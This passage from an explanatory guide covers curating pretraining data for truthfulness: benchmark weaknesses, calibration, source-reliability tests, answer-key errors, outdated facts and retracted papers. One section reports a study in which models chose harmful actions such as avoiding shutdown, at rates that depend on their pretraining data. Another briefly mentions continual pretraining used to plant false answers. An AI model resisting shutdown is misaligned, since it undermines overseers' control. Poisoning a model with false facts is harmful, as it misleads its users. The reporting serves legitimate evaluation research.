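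These calculations don't account for random variation between training runs. If runs that differed only in their random starting values typically varied by one point, the gap between two single runs would vary by about 1.4 points. Averaging three runs of each kind would reduce that to 0.8. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so six would cost about $240,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Smaller models would be cheaper, but they might not show the same effects.

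### What TruthfulQA can still measure

Lin, Hilton and Evans released TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether models repeat misconceptions learned from human writing. The best model at the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The benchmark's January 2025 update, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, reported that the most capable models now often scored highest and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance.

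TruthfulQA's multiple-choice versions have had faults. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could score 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. One weakness was that several wrong options often paraphrased one another, so a model could pick the odd one out. The benchmark's creators then made a version with one right and one wrong answer per question. Models' scores on the two versions were closely correlated, so most models had probably not been exploiting the flaw.

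The new version has a different weakness. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It identified true answers 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions, where guessing would give 50%. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This matters for curation because a corpus with more refutations could teach a model that the answer beginning with "No" is usually right.

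Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most helped their classifier, which left 476 of 790 and cut its accuracy to 52.2%. They found a worse problem in HaluEval, one of the tests in the earlier experiment on mathematical training. Its made-up answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3, so most of the made-up answers can be identified by length alone.

*BenchMarker* (2026) reports finding 47% of a sample of TruthfulQA's questions on the web, where a crawler could have collected them. The test is still widely used and can quickly show whether a model repeats famous myths. But neither 790 questions nor 476 would be enough to reliably detect a three-point improvement, and results on famous myths are weak evidence about errors on obscure subjects.

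### Testing recall and confidence

Newer tests use direct factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests knowledge in fields such as law, health and business. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero.

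A curator should look at the parts of this score separately. Claude Fable 5.2's figures imply that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered another 9%. When it did not give the right answer, it therefore gave a wrong one more than half the time. The lowest such rate is 4%, for a version of Gemini 4, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, presumably because it declines most questions. A filter that made a model more cautious could lower this rate without teaching it any facts.

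Tests for leading models are often too hard for small experimental ones. Tice and colleagues' unfiltered model got only 11% on PopQA, the test of obscure facts, and a curator can learn little from questions that both models in a comparison miss. Questions that a similar model gets right about half the time are more useful. Before later training, a model may not follow instructions, so the curator can instead compare the probabilities it gives to a true answer and a plausible false one.

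A test should ask about each fact in several ways. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters that, after training on false answers, repeated them on all 55 direct prompts. But it chose the true answer on 9 of 11 multiple-choice questions and rejected all 11 false statements when asked to judge them. A multiple-choice test alone would have made the model look almost unharmed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes a benchmark that asks ten questions about each fact, which is a sensible number to copy.

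Calibration tests compare a model's confidence with how often it is right. To calculate the usual measure, expected calibration error, we sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model has 90% confidence in 600 answers and gets 80% of them right, and has 60% confidence in another 400 and gets 55% right. Its error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A model that expressed 60% confidence in every answer and was right 60% of the time would have an error of zero, but its confidence would not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. *Know2Guess* (2026) therefore also reports how often a model declines to answer usefully and how often it does so unnecessarily.

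Style-based filters call for one more test. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes showing a model obviously true and obviously false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then asking about surprising ones, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between tracking what was true and tracking what sounded true. A curator who tested the two models at only one point might test one of them while it was tracking what sounded true, so it is worth testing several saved versions of each.

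### Poor sources and conflicting evidence

The tests described so far measure what a model has learned. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) measured whether models ignore poor sources in their prompts. They generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address. They told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the percentage of errors when the poor source was an unattributed, conspiratorial document.

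| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only the poor source has the answer | 99.3 | 46.7 | 100.0 |
| Prefer *Britannica* when the two sources conflict | 11.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Leave the poor source's claims out of a summary | 20.5 | 8.0 | 42.2 |

The models could identify which sources were better, but their outputs often did not reflect this. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Most were tested on 600 questions per task, which gives a margin of error of up to four percentage points.

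Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that pretraining on documents labelled with their sources might help, so their test is a natural way to evaluate such metadata conditioning, provided the curator also uses unfamiliar sources. When they replaced the synthetic documents with real news articles, whose styles were more alike, GPT-4o's errors on conflicting claims rose from an average of 20.3% to 28.8%. This suggests that the models had partly relied on style.

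Sometimes good sources conflict, and the right response is to acknowledge it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure this by splitting an answer into single claims and checking each against every document the model received. A claim has a conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. One score is the share of claims with a conflict. The other averages

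contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

over all the claims. Lower is better for both. If an answer consists of the single claim that coffee helps people lose weight, and three documents support it while one contradicts it, the scores are 1 and 0.25. A document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it, so an answer that describes both positions can score zero.

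When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-Mini 100 questions with conflicting evidence, about 51% of its claims had a conflict, and asking for balance barely changed that. The method's main weakness for a curator is that it weights every document equally. If one of the documents came from the Flat Earth Society, a model could improve its score by hedging about the shape of the Earth. An answer that made no definite claims could also score well. The measure is useful for contested claims with competent sources on each side, but misleading for settled ones.

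### When the corpus and the answer key share a mistake

Every answer key reflects somebody's view of the truth. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from pairs of documents that contradict each other about health. One question is "Can coffee help you lose weight?" The key's answer is yes, based on an analysis that found caffeine "might promote" weight loss. A model could reasonably answer that the effect is small or uncertain, but the test accepts only yes or no.

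Answer keys also contain plain mistakes. Liu and colleagues examined 50 cases where their method disagreed with the expected answer and found that wrong or outdated labels caused 28 of them. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a popular test of short factual answers as *SimpleQA Verified*, partly because some of the original labels were wrong.

A mistake in the answer key does more damage when the corpus contains the same mistake. Suppose a curator uses one encyclopedia both to filter the corpus and to write 1,000 test questions, and the encyclopedia is wrong about 50 of them.

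| | Control model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 950 questions with a correct key | 600 | 630 |
| Right on the 50 questions with a wrong key | 30 | 5 |
| Repeats the encyclopedia's mistake on those 50 | 15 | 45 |
| Score according to the key | 61.5% | 67.5% |
| True accuracy | 63.0% | 63.5% |

The test shows a gain of six points, but the real gain is half a point. This could easily happen in practice. The answers in one part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) come from facts that its developers confirmed in Wikipedia, so a model trained on a corpus that favoured Wikipedia would have an advantage there even where Wikipedia was wrong.

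The best protection is to write the answer key from evidence that the filter never used, such as measurements, archives, court records and the output of programs. The key should include some questions that the authorities the filter relies on most once got wrong and later corrected. People can also check every question that only one model answers correctly. In the example with 1,300 questions, they would check about 195 and find the errors in the key that are most likely to affect the result. A few of the questions on which both models agree also need checking, because the models may be making the same mistake.

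### Separate scores for settled and contested claims

A single truthfulness score treats caution as a virtue everywhere or nowhere. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) offers a precedent for splitting it. Its researchers corrected the labels in existing fact-checking tests and moved the ambiguous examples into a separate collection. A curator could do the same, and score the answers as follows:

| Answer | Settled claim | Contested claim |
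|---|---|---|
| States one answer with confidence | Right or wrong, according to the key | Overconfident |
| Describes a dispute | False balance | Right, if it reports the main positions and their evidence accurately |
| "I don't know" | Neither right nor wrong | Incomplete |

Evaluators should never average the two scores, because a high score for hedging about minimum wages could then offset a low score for hedging about boiling points. Reviewers who did not work on the filter should decide which claims are contested before anyone sees the models' answers. Otherwise a curator could reclassify a question that a model answered badly.

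### Whether later training erases the difference

People rarely use a model straight after pretraining, so a filter is worth using only if its effects persist through later training. Tice and colleagues provide the best evidence, though they studied behaviour rather than truthfulness. They gave each model descriptions of situations in which an AI could act as its developers intended or do something harmful, such as avoid being shut down. The model trained on unfiltered data chose the harmful action 45% of the time. The model trained without most text about AI chose it 31% of the time, and a model trained on a corpus with about 1% AI-written documents showing AI systems behaving well chose it 9% of the time.

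All the models then received the same training on example conversations and preferred answers. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the model with the good examples did so 9% of the time. A model pretrained on extra examples of bad behaviour did worse than the unfiltered model before this training, choosing the harmful action 51% of the time, but did better than it afterwards. Tests run before this training can therefore be a poor guide to how the finished model behaves.

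These results warrant caution. The largest effect came from adding documents, whereas a truth filter mostly removes them. Tice and colleagues also trained each version once and did not use reinforcement learning, which most developers now use. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* covers that stage for a model with 1 billion parameters. About nine-tenths of the measurable trace of training on particular documents remained after all later training. However, the trace shows only that the model was trained on a document, not that it treats the contents as true.

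The effects of pretraining may also return after release. Geodesic Research reports that further training on harmless text moved its 6.9-billion-parameter models back towards the behaviour they had shown right after pretraining. If the same happens with misconceptions, a company that adapts a model for its own use could bring back ones that the developer had suppressed. Nobody appears to have tested this for a truth filter.

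### Outdated claims

Tests go out of date, just as corpora do. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined time-sensitive questions from five popular benchmarks. By July 2025, the share of outdated answers ranged from 24% to 64% across the benchmarks, and was 37% in TruthfulQA. These figures are approximate because the researchers' system for finding current answers was right about 90% of the time. One answer key still gave China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

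Models lose marks for up-to-date answers when the answer key is old. This happened to GPT-4o-mini 23% of the time on TruthfulQA questions whose answers can change. Updating a corpus could therefore lower the score of a model trained on it. Each question needs a date, as in "Which country had the most people in 2020?", or an answer key that somebody keeps current.

Claims go out of date at different speeds, so they need different review dates. The name of a prime minister needs checking after every election, a city's population perhaps once a year, and the boiling point of water hardly ever. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) describes models that predict how long a fact is likely to remain true, which could help set these dates automatically. A prime minister can resign without warning, so news of a change should trigger a review before the scheduled date.

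### Retracted papers

After a journal retracts a paper, the paper's claims often remain in other documents. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual public attention. The models classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. An earlier study that Thelwall cites suggests that such models may completely fail to account for retractions when they answer questions about a paper's subject.

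The models often justified their answers by pointing out that the abstract didn't mention a retraction. In another set, three papers had "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and the models noticed in eight of nine cases. This suggests putting the retraction in the text of every copy of the paper, instead of relying on a separate notice that the model may never connect to it. But the experiments with warnings on planted documents showed that a notice may not stop the model from absorbing the claims that follow. For a paper with fabricated results, it is safer to remove the full text and keep the notice and a short account of its claims.

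How to treat a retracted paper depends on why the journal retracted it. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) reports that AI models attributed only 1,540 of 16,663 retraction notices (9%) to fraud. Other reasons included honest error, plagiarism and disputes over authorship. A plagiarised result may still be true, so deleting every page that mentions it could remove sound information.

Language models are not reliable enough to supply the reason for a retraction from memory. When asked about a retracted paper on superconductivity, one model gave fabricated data as the reason. According to the journal's notice, the paper was retracted because it misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing. These models also cannot identify papers that deserve retraction. When Thelwall asked Gemma 3 to look for clear errors in published articles, it reported finding them in at least 97% of the articles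 in each journal.

### Updating a model or retraining it

A developer can correct a finished model by retraining it from scratch or by continuing pretraining on the corrected text. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that adding text late can work nearly as well as adding it early. After later training, models made harmful choices 13.2% of the time when the good examples had been added throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when they had been added only at the end, in 1 billion tokens of continual pretraining. Retraining from scratch would have taken about 550 billion tokens.

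Half of that final billion was text the model had already seen, which helps keep it from forgetting other things. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that replaying even 1% of general text during later training helped a very small model keep what it had learned. New text needs the same checks as the original corpus, because Churina and colleagues used continual pretraining to replace true answers with false ones.

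Continual pretraining suits facts that have changed, such as who is prime minister, because the old documents were right at the time. It is less suitable when a source turns out to be fraudulent, because the model may have learned thousands of the source's claims, and the curator can't correct a false claim that nobody has noticed. Retraining without the source is more thorough, but few developers would do it for a single source. The practical course is to correct the worst claims now and drop the source from the next model's corpus.

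### A procedure for corrections

Suppose a journal retracts a trial that reported a benefit from a heart drug. The curator can deal with it in six steps:

1. Log the decision, with the journal's own reason for the retraction and the name of whoever approved the change.
2. Set a review date, in case another team repeats the trial.
3. Find the affected documents. Search for the paper's title and identification number, then for news reports and reviews that describe the result in other words.
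4. Correct each document according to how much it relies on the trial. A review that combined it with 20 others may need only a note, whereas a news report about nothing else may need to go.
5. Update the model if the claim could do harm, or leave the correction for the next training run.
6. Retest the model on the drug, on similar drugs and on unrelated facts, both straight after the update and after any later training.

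Finding the affected documents is the hardest step, as it is for theorems that rest on a refuted hypothesis. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular answer. They rely on approximations because measuring this directly, by retraining the model without the document, would take far too much compute. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that no method was best at every task and that simpler tools sometimes did as well. A curator might therefore start with an ordinary text search and use attribution if the model still repeats a claim after the obvious sources are removed.

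Whoever writes the questions for the retest should not see the replacement text, so that the questions don't echo its wording.
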